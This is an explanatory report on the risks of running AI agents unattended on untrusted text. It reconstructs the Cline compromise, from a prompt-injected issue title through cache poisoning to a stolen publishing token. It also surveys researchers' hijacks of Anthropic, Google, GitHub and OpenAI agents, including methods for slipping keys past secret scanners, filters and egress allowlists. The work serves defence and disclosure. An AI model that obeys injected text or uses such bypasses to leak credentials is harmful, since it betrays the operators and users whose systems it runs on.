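# Running AI agents unattended on untrusted input: risks, permissions and monitoring

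## What changes when an agent runs unattended on outside text

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses which tools to call to complete a task. The model produces only text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to run a command, query a service or change something. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Companies and open-source projects use agents to sort bug reports, answer support tickets, correct documentation and write code.

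Some agents work only while a person is present and giving them instructions. Others start on a trigger, such as a set time, an incoming email or a new bug report. An unattended agent is one that starts on a trigger and whose actions take effect before a person reviews them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, treats work without continuous human intervention as the normal purpose of these systems. It also advises organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

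That caution is due in large part to what agents read. Untrusted input is any text that someone outside the operator's control could have written or altered, such as an email, a web page, the title of a bug report, or the output of a tool that fetched one of these. Agents often need to read such text to do their job, as when a program sorts mail from strangers.

### One run, from event to effect

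*Meet the Workflows* (2026), by GitHub Next, a team at the code-hosting site GitHub, includes a complete half-page agent. The agent triages issues, the bug reports, questions and requests that users post on a project's public page.

A run can start when a user the maintainers have never met opens an issue. The agent's definition lists "opened" and "reopened" as triggers, so GitHub's automation service starts a run with a five-minute limit. The software gives the model the operator's instructions: find the open issues that have no label, choose one of seven labels for each (such as "bug" or "question"), skip any issue that already has an owner, and explain the choice in a comment. The model responds with a tool call that lists the unlabelled issues. The software then adds their titles and bodies to the same growing text as the instructions. The model may make more tool calls to look things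 up in the code.

Finally, the model requests a label and a comment. It cannot post them itself because it only has permission to read issues, so the request goes to a separate component that rejects any label outside the seven. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the security design behind these workflows, says that this component holds every proposed change until the agent has exited and then checks it. A change that waits for such a check is a staged write. The label and comment then appear on the project's page before any maintainer has read the issue or the comment.

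The person who triggers the triage agent has no rights over the project. GitHub Next notes that a public project may have to turn off "lockdown mode", which restricts the agent to material from trusted contributors, because otherwise the agent would never see the issues it is meant to sort. Its instructions also cover all unlabelled issues, so when one stranger triggers the agent, it also reads any unlabelled issues that other strangers have left in the queue.

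### Why the model has no firm line between instruction and data

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The operator's instructions and the stranger's issue are both in that sequence. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model makes no underlying distinction between data and instructions; there is only ever a "next token".

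He compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written site passes them to the database as part of its own query. Programmers can prevent that with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to receive data separately from instructions.

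Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model follows as an instruction even though it did not come from the operator. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the agent fetches or receives. In David C's example, a recruiter's program scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The candidate has no access to the program and only has to write something that it will later process. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls that he coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. The term dates from 2022, and "indirect prompt injection" appeared in the title of a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues.

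Developers wrap each part of the input in role tags that mark it as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to rank the roles in that order. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect these tags from the model's internal activations. The training text was identical under every tag, so the probes could learn only the trace that the tag itself leaves. The researchers then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages from the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent under the correct tags, 83 per cent with all tags removed, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation wrapped in "user" tags. The apparent source of the text depended on its style and hardly at all on its tag.

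This evidence comes from only one conversation on one model, but the same study also links the effect to attacks. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2 per cent where the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70 per cent where they measured the most.

Models also follow the ranking of roles unevenly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with contradictory demands, such as an operator's instruction to reply in a structured data format and a user's request for plain prose. Each model could follow either demand on its own at least 94 per cent of the time. When the two conflicted, the share of replies that followed the operator ranged from 10 per cent for one model to 96 per cent for another. The tests used openly downloadable models and harmless conflicts over format and style, so the figures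 do not transfer to an attack on a leading commercial system, but they do suggest that training makes some models much more likely than others to follow the operator. Markers and written warnings around outside text can strengthen this tendency, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. How often injected instructions succeed depends heavily on the model and on the attacker's persistence.

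Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully protect an agent. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside text can distort a model's judgment without containing any instruction. Its example is a scientific paper that gets a more favorable review from an agent because the text calls it the best work in its field. An issue that describes a trivial fault in urgent language could mislead a triage agent in the same way.

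### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

A misled model matters only because of what it can do. Computer security called this problem the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost.

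The compiler had permission to write to the billing file and did so on behalf of a user who had no such permission. A program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the company and the user, and "no way to keep them apart". His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only with a capability that the user had supplied, and the user had none for the billing file.

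An agent that reads strangers' text has the same problem as Hardy's compiler, but the problem is harder to fix. Hardy could repair the compiler because separate pieces of code produced its two kinds of output. A model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's mixed together in one text, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and tells designers to limit the damage instead of waiting for a fix. He recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whichever party's information it is processing, a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger on GitHub may comment on a public issue but may not label it, so even GitHub Next's modest triage agent breaks the rule, because it can apply seven labels. Most useful agents will break the rule somewhere, and the operator has to decide which extra privileges are tolerable.

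A handier test for data theft is whether one agent has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. If it does, an attacker can plant an instruction to fetch the data and send it to him. Removing any one part prevents this. An agent with no private data can leak only what is already public. If the agent reads no untrusted content, the attacker has no way to reach it, though it may still disclose something by mistake. If it cannot communicate outward, the attacker receives nothing, even if the agent collects private data. In Willison's long list of past cases, software companies usually fixed the product by blocking outward communication.

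It is hard to find every route by which an agent can send data out. It can request a web address, load an image, offer a link for someone to click or comment on a public issue. The triage agent therefore has two of the three ingredients by design, since it reads untrusted text and can send data out. The risk depends on whether it can also reach private data. It might be able to on GitHub's automation service. GitHub explains that, by default, all the parts of a job share one zone of trust, and any process on the machine can read the keys and tokens stored in settings and files.

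The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker can still make an agent with no secrets flood a project with pointless issues or post objectionable links. The attacker only needs to influence text the agent reads, and the agent only needs a tool that can write.

### What the absent person was doing

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent opens a documentation page where someone has hidden an instruction to install a package. In a cautious configuration, the agent shows her the install command and waits for approval. She has never heard of the package, wonders what it has to do with her test, and refuses.

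The developer might also have clicked "yes" without reading, as people do after many such requests. Willison noted in 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now starts in "auto mode" on several subscription plans, meaning that software instead of the user approves most actions. People therefore watch attended sessions less closely than the word "attended" implies. Still, the developer chose the task, knows roughly what it should involve and can stop the program if she sees something odd.

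When a stranger's issue can start the same agent with the same tools, nobody is there to refuse the install command. The attacker no longer has to wait for a developer to open the right page, because opening the issue starts the run. He can also choose the time, such as a holiday weekend. If the attempt fails, he can open another issue, and because a model's output varies from run to run, wording that failed once may work later. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so an attack that works 2 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance may be lower, because a model that ignores a phrase once will often ignore it again, or higher, because an attacker can learn from each failure. If the agent's definition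 is public, as GitHub Next's are, he can practise on a copy. Repeated attempts on a live target are riskier for him, since failed tool calls leave traces that an alert operator could catch.

Credentials, the keys and tokens that let their holder act on a system, differ less clearly between the two cases. The developer's agent may well hold more power than the triage agent. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on personal computers that run with all the rights of the user who launched them. But a job that runs at two in the morning needs a credential that works with nobody there to unlock it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns about keys that never change, keys that several agents share, and permissions that a system checks only at start-up. If the system doesn't check again, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision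 long after the circumstances behind it have changed.

A developer has usually looked at an agent's result by the time she closes her session. A scheduled agent's result may become the input of the next run before anyone has looked at it. Zhang and colleagues describe outside text that enters an agent's stored memory and acts as an instruction in a later turn. *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, demonstrates an attack on the coding tool Cline in which an issue title could reach a nightly publishing job through shared storage. Errors can also spread this way without an attacker. If a triage agent labels a serious security bug as a "question" and another scheduled agent closes all questions after thirty days, the bug report disappears from the open issues even though both agents did what their operators asked.

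Problems also take longer to discover. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and that other agents trust. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. The audit log records every action under the trusted agent's name, so the activity looks normal and detection is delayed. This can happen outside the example too, because an agent's actions are logged under the same name whether or not it has been misled.

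### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege applies to unattended agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes it among its design rules for shared computers. It says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (as reproduced in Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005). The main reason they give is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. The principle suits agents well because the limit holds whatever the model does, and the operator doesn't have to guess how an attacker will word an attack.

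A few lines of configuration limit GitHub Next's triage agent to reading issues, proposing one of seven labels and proposing a comment, and stop it after five minutes. An attacker who fully controls the model can do only those things, provided that the surrounding software enforces the limits. The attacker can still choose the wording of a comment that appears on the project's page.

How much protection this gives depends on the job. An agent that sorts issues needs very little authority. One that fixes the bugs described in those issues must edit and run code, and even the minimum privileges for that work are enough to do harm. David C concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

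## The Cline incident, from an issue title to a compromised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs as a code editor extension or a command-line program. Its maintainers develop it publicly on GitHub, and on 21 December 2025 they added another agent to triage incoming issues. On 17 February 2026, someone outside the project published an unauthorised version of the command-line program, using a publishing token that anyone with a GitHub account could have obtained through the triage agent.

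Security researcher Adnan Khan, who writes as adnanthekhan, found the weakness in late December and later published a full account of it. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives Cline's version of events. The two agree on how the attack could work, but neither identifies the attacker, and parts of the story are inferred.

### What the triage agent could do

The agent ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, through a ready-made component from Anthropic that runs its Claude models. Normally only people with write access to a project can start the component, but Cline's maintainers changed a setting so that anyone could start it by opening an issue. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Security* (2025), part of the component's documentation, had marked this setting "RISKY" and reserved it for jobs with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling issues. Khan notes that published research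 by Aikido Security, a software-security company, also describes this misconfiguration.

Cline's agent could run any shell command, read, write and edit files, fetch web pages and search the web. That is far more than GitHub Next's triage agent can do.

GitHub gives each job a token for acting on the project, and the maintainers took the precaution of limiting this one to reading the code and writing to issues. The only other secret in the job was the API key for Claude. In theory, a stranger who took over the agent could run up Cline's Claude bill and tamper with its issues, but could not change the code or publish a release.

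### From an issue title to code the model never saw

The job pasted each issue's title into the agent's prompt. Khan tested this on his own copy of Cline's repository. He wrote a title that looked like a tool error, with an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many he made.

The package appeared to come from Cline itself. When a GitHub user forks a project, or makes a personal copy of it, GitHub links the copy's saved changes to the original. Snyk, a security company that works with Cline, explains in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that anyone can then use the original project's address to fetch a change that an attacker saved in a fork, even after the attacker deletes the fork.

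The agent installed the package with npm, the standard installer for JavaScript. A package can include a script that npm runs automatically during installation. The model chose the install command and received some of its output, but it never received the script. A more cautious model might have refused, or downloaded the package and read it first. Once the model issued the command, though, it could not check the script before npm ran it.

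From then on the attacker had his own program running on the job's machine and no longer needed the model. The remaining steps were conventional attacks on build systems. A model more resistant to injection would help only by stopping the install.

### How the triage job could reach the release job

Building software usually means downloading many other packages. To save time, GitHub Actions keeps a cache of files that one job saves and later jobs restore. Each entry has a key. Cline's nightly release job, which published a test version at about 2 a.m. UTC, used a key made from the operating system's name and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the project's dependency list. The project is public, so an attacker could work out the same key.

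Jobs that run on a project's default branch, its main line of code, share one cache. The triage job and the nightly job both ran there, so either could write any cache entry, even if its definition never mentioned caching.

GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. Khan's method gets around this by filling the cache. GitHub gives each project 10 GB by default and discards the least recently used entries when the total exceeds the limit (GitHub, 2025). The attacker writes more than 10 GB of junk, waits for GitHub to discard the genuine entries, and saves altered files under the freed keys. When the nightly job next runs, it restores those files and runs the attacker's code while holding the tokens for publishing Cline.

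The speed of eviction matters because a job can write to the cache only while it is running. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced hourly checks instead of daily ones, but Khan and Rizwan both say that GitHub now evicts entries immediately. If so, an attacker needs only one run of a few minutes, whereas with hourly checks they might have to keep the triage job running for most of an hour or open a second issue.

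Khan had good reason to believe the faster figure. His *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes how he used the same technique in December 2025 on a project belonging to Angular, Google's web framework. He began with a test job that had a read-only token and no secrets, and that mishandled branch names. The next day a scheduled job sent him a bot account's access token. Google paid him $31,337 for the report. The compromise involved no AI agent, which shows that the second half of the Cline attack depends little on one.

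The Angular test also matters as evidence because Khan did not carry out the whole attack on Cline. He says he tested the prompt injection on his mirror and did no testing on Cline's repository, according to an update reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

An operator would have had trouble seeing the cache change. trackr.live's *GitHub Logs the Workflow Run, Not the Cache Write* explains that GitHub logs that a job ran but not what it wrote to the cache. Its companion article, *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, adds that a poisoned entry looks the same as a genuine one in the cache listing.

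### Why restricting the job's token did not help

The maintainers had made the job's ordinary GitHub token read-only, but the attack used a separate runtime token, which that restriction does not affect. GitHub Actions gives each running job a runtime token to reach services such as the cache. Khan's tool for this attack, Cacheract, extracts that token and uses it to write to the cache.

Cline's maintainers never chose to grant this access. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) says GitHub previously issued a token that could read and write the cache for every kind of event, including those that outsiders can trigger. Someone reviewing the triage job's definition line by line would have correctly found that it had limited rights over the code and no publishing secrets.

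*The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (adnanthekhan, 2024) had already publicly described the danger of cache poisoning nineteen months before Cline added its agent. Khan recalls that until then he and most other developers thought it was safe to run a stranger's code in a job with a read-only token and no secrets.

Since 26 June 2026, GitHub has by default given a job a read-only cache token if it shares the default branch's cache and someone other than a project collaborator can trigger it. A job that runs when a stranger opens an issue meets both conditions if it shares that cache, although GitHub's announcement does not mention that trigger. An exact copy of Cline's triage job should therefore no longer be able to plant a cache entry on github.com.

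An agent that runs on a schedule is still exposed to untrusted input. GitHub lets scheduled jobs keep full write access because outsiders cannot start them, but a nightly job that reads the day's new issues takes in as much text from strangers as one triggered by each new issue. If such an agent has a shell, it could still poison the cache.

### Why nightly tokens could publish production releases

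Cline separated its nightly test releases from its production releases. The production job did not restore files from the cache, and Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval. But the registries, the public services where users download software, did not enforce the same separation.

Cline published its editor extension on two of them, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. On both, a publishing token is tied to a publisher and can be used to publish any of that publisher's extensions. Cline's nightly and production extensions had the same publisher. On npm, which is a registry as well as an installer, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline published its nightly and production command-line programs as versions of the same package.

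Anyone who stole a nightly token could therefore upload a production release from their own computer. This would bypass the approval step, because that step was part of Cline's release process and the registry did not enforce it.

### From the private report to the unauthorised release

On 1 January 2026, eleven days after Cline introduced the weakness, Khan reported it through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. He emailed again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February. He received only one reply, which gave a ticket number and looked automatic.

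Khan's report was private, but Bargury (2026) found in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* that the mirror Khan tested on was a public repository, where anyone could read his test issues from 2 January. Khan confirmed to Bargury that the mirror had been public "until recently".

Bargury reconstructed the next events from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. At 03:39 UTC on 28 January, 27 days after Khan's report, an account called "glthub-actions", with an "l" where the real name has an "i", forked Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later it opened issue #8904, whose title closely followed one of Khan's tests. About five minutes later, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". It kept opening and closing test issues until 31 January.

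Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs began failing at a final clean-up step that rarely fails, and the step produced no output. Khan, who had been checking Cline's public job records for signs of an attack, recognised the pattern because Cacheract overwrites that step, and a faulty overwrite makes it fail silently.

Khan published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after his private report and 12 days after issue #8904. Cline's maintainers removed the triage job within half an hour and began rotating credentials (issuing new tokens and revoking the old ones). They rotated both extension tokens but, as Rizwan admits, deleted the wrong npm token. They then checked npm's token page for their organisation, which showed no active tokens. The exposed token was still active but did not appear there.

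They had a second chance the next day, when an anonymous correspondent told Khan that he held working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed the message on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all previously issued tokens. It had also checked its releases, including all 41 npm versions from the period, and found none that were unauthorised. That check could show only that nobody had yet published with a stolen token. Someone had to try the old token to find out whether it still worked, and Cline's rotation procedure now requires testing the actual credential.

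The token still worked on 17 February, when an unknown person used it at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time to publish version 2.3.0. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers from the package's metadata that Cline had adopted "trusted publishing", in which GitHub Actions obtains a short-lived token for each release. But Cline had apparently not disabled the older method, which uses long-lived tokens.

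StepSecurity, a company that monitors software registries, flagged the release fourteen minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, explains that it was published from a user account instead of through the usual automated process, and that it lacked the signed record linking earlier releases to the job that built them. None of the sources gives the time when Cline's maintainers first learned of the release. They published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, according to Cline's advisory in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). The bad version had been the current one for about eight hours.

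Cline now publishes to npm only with short-lived tokens and signed build records. These alone would not stop a poisoned cache because, as trackr.live points out, a genuine job that builds from tampered files still produces a valid record. Cline also removed the cache from every job that handles publishing credentials, which closes that route.

### How the token was probably stolen

Cline confirms that the thief used a real publishing token that its maintainers had meant to revoke. Khan's tests show that a stranger could hijack the triage agent, and GH Archive shows that someone opened issue #8904, which was designed to do so. A poisoned cache appears to have caused the nightly jobs to fail. This evidence does not prove that the issue led to the theft of the token.

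Bargury makes that connection with "high confidence". His best evidence is the issue's title and the package it pointed to, whose install script downloaded and ran a second script. The account's owner had deleted the second script, and Bargury writes that he could not recover it, although his list of evidence marks one copy as recovered. He does not show its contents, so the claim that it poisoned the cache and sent out Cline's tokens depends on the resemblance to Khan's method.

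The dates fit only loosely. The next nightly release after issue #8904 was due at about 2 a.m. on 29 January, but the first suspicious failure Khan reports came on 31 January. The later test issues could explain the delay. The failures could also mean that the poisoning was partly broken, so it is unclear whether those runs leaked any tokens.

Other accounts are more cautious. Khan thought the triage job was the most obvious way in but called the attacker's starting point "unclear". SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief obtained the token. Rizwan's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done and does not mention issue #8904. Bargury's reconstruction is still the most plausible available, since it accounts for the issue, the failures and the stolen token, and none of these sources offers an alternative. It still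 lacks a record of the token leaving a nightly job, which Cline or GitHub would be best placed to find.

Snyk, by contrast, overstates the flaw's role when it says that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" eight days after the disclosure. Cline had removed the triage job by then. The thief needed only the token, and may have had it for more than two weeks.

His motive is also uncertain. Bargury thinks he was a bug hunter proving a point, partly because the day before, the same account had tested a different attack on a repository that New Relic, a software company, had set up for such attempts. The harmless release would fit that explanation.

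### What the release did, and how many people installed it

The unauthorised release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added install script. The script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. Rizwan says this posed no security risk. Likhith disagrees, because OpenClaw can run permanently in the background with access to passwords and keys. Plate reports that the release did not install or start that background service, which would mean OpenClaw sat unused on most affected machines. The same script could as easily have installed a program that stole credentials.

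Neither Cline's advisory nor its post-mortem gives a number of installations. The figure of about 4,000 comes from StepSecurity and counts downloads. It looks reasonable, since Plate gives 418,545 downloads of Cline's npm package over the thirty days to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. But automated build systems also download packages, so the number of people affected may be well below 4,000. The five million installs cited in accounts of the case are of Cline's editor extension, which the unauthorised release did not affect.

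The advisory rates the incident as low severity, which fairly describes the release's effect on its users. Bargury objects that a stranger had gained the power to publish software as Cline, and by that measure the incident was severe.

### Permissions and warning signs at each step

The later steps in this table follow the probable route of the theft.

| Step | Permission that allowed it | Signal that someone saw or could have seen |
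|---|---|---|
| A stranger starts the agent | A setting let any GitHub user trigger the job | The setting was in the job's public definition, and Anthropic's documentation marked it "RISKY" |
| The issue title becomes an instruction | The job pasted the title into the prompt | A title about installing software; GH Archive preserved the one on issue #8904 |
| The agent installs the attacker's package | Unrestricted shell and network access | An install command in the record of a job that only needed to answer issues |
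| The install script runs | npm runs such scripts automatically | A connection from the job's machine to an unfamiliar server |
| Altered files replace genuine cache entries | A runtime token with write access to the shared cache | More than 10 GB of new cache data; GitHub's log does not record the writes themselves |
| The nightly job restores the files and exposes its tokens | The job used the shared cache while holding publishing tokens | Clean-up steps failed without output from 31 January to 3 February, and Khan noticed |
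| The npm token survives rotation | A long-lived token that nobody tested after the supposed revocation | The anonymous message of 10 February; a trial use of the old token |
| The thief publishes version 2.3.0 | A token valid for both nightly and production releases, with the older publishing method still switched on | A different publisher and no signed build record; StepSecurity noticed within fourteen minutes |

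## Other agents taken over through the text they read

Between June 2025 and October 2026, security researchers used the kind of attack that worked on Cline's triage agent to take over agents made by Anthropic, Google, GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nearly all of these were demonstrations, in which a researcher attacked a test copy or their own account, told the vendor and later published the results. The clearest exception is a malicious file that a security company found on a customer's computer. The cases below are grouped by where the agent ran, because that largely determines what an attacker can steal and who can notice.

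### Agents that work on code repositories

In December 2025 Aikido Security disclosed a flaw in the issue-triage job of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line agent. Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* that the job put the title and body of each new issue into the model's prompt. Google's developers had passed this text in through environment variables, which are named values that the operating system hands to a program. This guards against an older attack, in which a crafted title becomes part of a shell command, but not against prompt injection, because the model still reads the text.

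The agent's configuration listed only four commands: print text, view an issue, comment on an issue and edit an issue. The job also held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token with write access. Aikido's researchers hid instructions in what looked like a complaint about a broken login button, and the model copied keys into the body of the issue. On a public project, anyone could have read them. Limiting the agent to four commands didn't prevent the leak because one of them was editing an issue.

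Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the job within four days of the report. Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same pattern in their build systems, but he doesn't name them, and he says only some of the affected jobs are confirmed to be exploitable. Aikido sells a scanner for the problem, which is a reason for some caution about the claim of how widespread it is.

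OpenAI's component for its agent Codex, like Anthropic's for Claude Code, refuses by default to run for people without write access to the project, and an operator has to weaken two separate settings before the attack works. When Aikido switched off this check in Anthropic's component, it could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token, even when Claude fetched the issue with a tool instead of receiving it in the prompt. Keeping strangers' text out of the prompt therefore gives little protection if the agent reads it through a tool.

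#### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack he named "Comment and Control", a pun on "command and control", the server from which an attacker directs hijacked machines. In this attack, the attacker uses GitHub instead of such a server, sending instructions as GitHub text and receiving the stolen keys the same way. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, describes three targets. Guan attacked Anthropic's tool first, then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, including Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, to test the idea on Google's and GitHub's tools.

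Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It placed each pull request's title directly in the prompt, did not restrict the agent's tools, and passed the job's keys to every command the agent ran. Guan wrote a title that led the model to list those keys and report them as a "security finding" in a public comment. The same output went into the job's log, which maintainers seldom read. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that start on a pull request from someone else's fork, so a stranger could steal keys only from projects that had overridden this protection. Guan says such projects exist but does not say how many.

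Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid Guan a bounty of $100. It told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and blocked the one command he had used to list the keys. Other commands can reveal the same information. Guan told SecurityWeek that he had not tried a full bypass after the fix, but that the agent still had far more tools than a security review needs (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

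An attacker could make Google's Gemini CLI Action post its own API key in public by writing an issue title followed by several increasingly insistent comments. Google paid a $1,337 bounty. According to Guan, Google responded by adding more warnings to the agent's standing instructions but did not change its tools. The warnings may make attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker who gets past them can do as much as before.

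GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code for the issues that people assign to it, was better defended. GitHub had removed sensitive keys from the environment of the agent's shell. It also scanned each change for anything that looked like a key before the agent could upload it, and a firewall blocked all but a list of approved sites. Guan got past all three:

- The filter covered the shell but not the other programs running beside it, and the shell could read their environments.
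- The scanner recognised keys by their usual format, so it missed them when the agent saved them in an encoded form.
- The firewall had to allow GitHub, because uploading code there is the agent's job.

The agent then published a file containing four credentials as part of an ordinary pull request.

Unlike the other two agents, Copilot does not start until a person assigns it an issue. Guan hid his instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub leaves out of the displayed page but the agent still receives. A maintainer would see a harmless request and approve it without seeing the instructions. This is a problem for any design that relies on a person to screen an agent's input.

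GitHub closed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. He replied with parts of the product's code showing that the filter was meant to stop this theft. GitHub then reopened the report and paid $500, but described the weakness as a known limitation of the architecture. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three companies issued a public advisory or a CVE number, which organisations use to track known vulnerabilities. A team that had pinned its job to an older version would have received no warning. Guan's account covers only demonstrations.

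#### A permission check that any app could pass

Anthropic's general-purpose component for running Claude Code on GitHub, which Cline used, is supposed to block users without write access to the project unless the operator allows them. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw in this check. The component checked whether a person had write access, but it let through every GitHub App, a type of automated account. Anyone can create an app, install it on their own repository and use it to open an issue on any public project, without that project's administrators having to install it. Only one of the component's two modes also checked that the user was human.

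RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security applied this to the triage job in Anthropic's Claude Code repository. The agent could list labels, and it could search, read and update issues. It could also run a few simple file-reading commands that Claude Code approves without asking. An agent following injected instructions could therefore read the job's environment variables and write them into an issue.

The most valuable credential let the job prove its identity to a server at Anthropic, which would issue a token with write access to the project's code. The triage agent's listed tools could only act on issues, but the credentials available in the same job were enough to rewrite the repository. A similar job ran in the component's own repository. Malicious code planted there could have spread to every project that used the component, including other Anthropic projects.

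RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing apps by default. He then reported a problem that existed even when the check worked. Anthropic's example triage job, which many projects had copied, used the same "RISKY" setting as Cline's. RyotaK objects that even a job limited to labelling issues can edit and delete other people's issues and holds an Anthropic API key, and that the component published a summary of each run where anyone could read it.

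The triage job's permission to edit issues also gave attackers a way into better-protected jobs. Many projects have a second, more powerful agent that runs only when a maintainer calls it. An attacker could steal the triage job's token, wait for a maintainer to open an issue that calls Claude, and change the text before the agent fetched it. The permission check would still pass because the maintainer had opened the issue. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability.

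Anthropic changed the component to ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. It also turned off the public summary by default, removed keys from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts, and restricted the arguments of the GitHub commands. The work took several rounds between February and April because RyotaK kept finding ways around the fixes. He received $4,800 in total. He mentions no attack that used the flawed check, but says a similar misconfiguration was exploited in the Cline case. Having reported about 50 separate ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands, he still advises against opening the component to strangers at all.

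#### Permission lists that allowed too much

An operator who blocks comments, logs and summaries may still leave a way for data to get out through a site that looks harmless. Claude Code has a tool for fetching web pages, and its developers had approved some sites in advance, including Hugging Face, where people share AI models. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-54316, explains that the approval covered every page on the site, including those an attacker could create. Requests to these pages needed no permission, and the operator's own list of allowed tools did not restrict them.

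An agent taken over by injected text can leak data without posting anything. Hugging Face counts file downloads from each repository. If the injected text makes the agent download the attacker's files in a pattern that encodes the data, the attacker can recover it from the counts. This method can carry only a little data, but an API key is short enough to leak through it.

The record rates the flaw 6.0 (medium) and lists it as fixed by Anthropic in version 2.1.163. On the day of publication, 23 June 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. The control that failed was an egress allowlist, which blocks a process from contacting any network destination not on the list. Such a list gives weak protection when it includes a whole site where strangers can publish.

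Google's Gemini CLI had a more direct failure. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces the advisory of 24 April, which describes two faults that arose when the program ran unattended. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* matches the advisory to CVE-2026-12537.

When someone uses Gemini CLI interactively, it does not load settings from a folder until the user says they trust that folder. In an automated job there was nobody to ask, so the program trusted every folder. A job that reviewed a stranger's pull request could therefore load the stranger's settings, which could make the job run the stranger's code without any need to persuade the model.

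The other fault concerned "yolo" mode, in which Gemini CLI approves its own actions. In that mode the program ignored the detailed list of permitted commands, so an agent allowed only to print text could run any command. Google had recommended a strict list for jobs that sort issues filed by strangers. People who followed that advice could wrongly believe they were protected.

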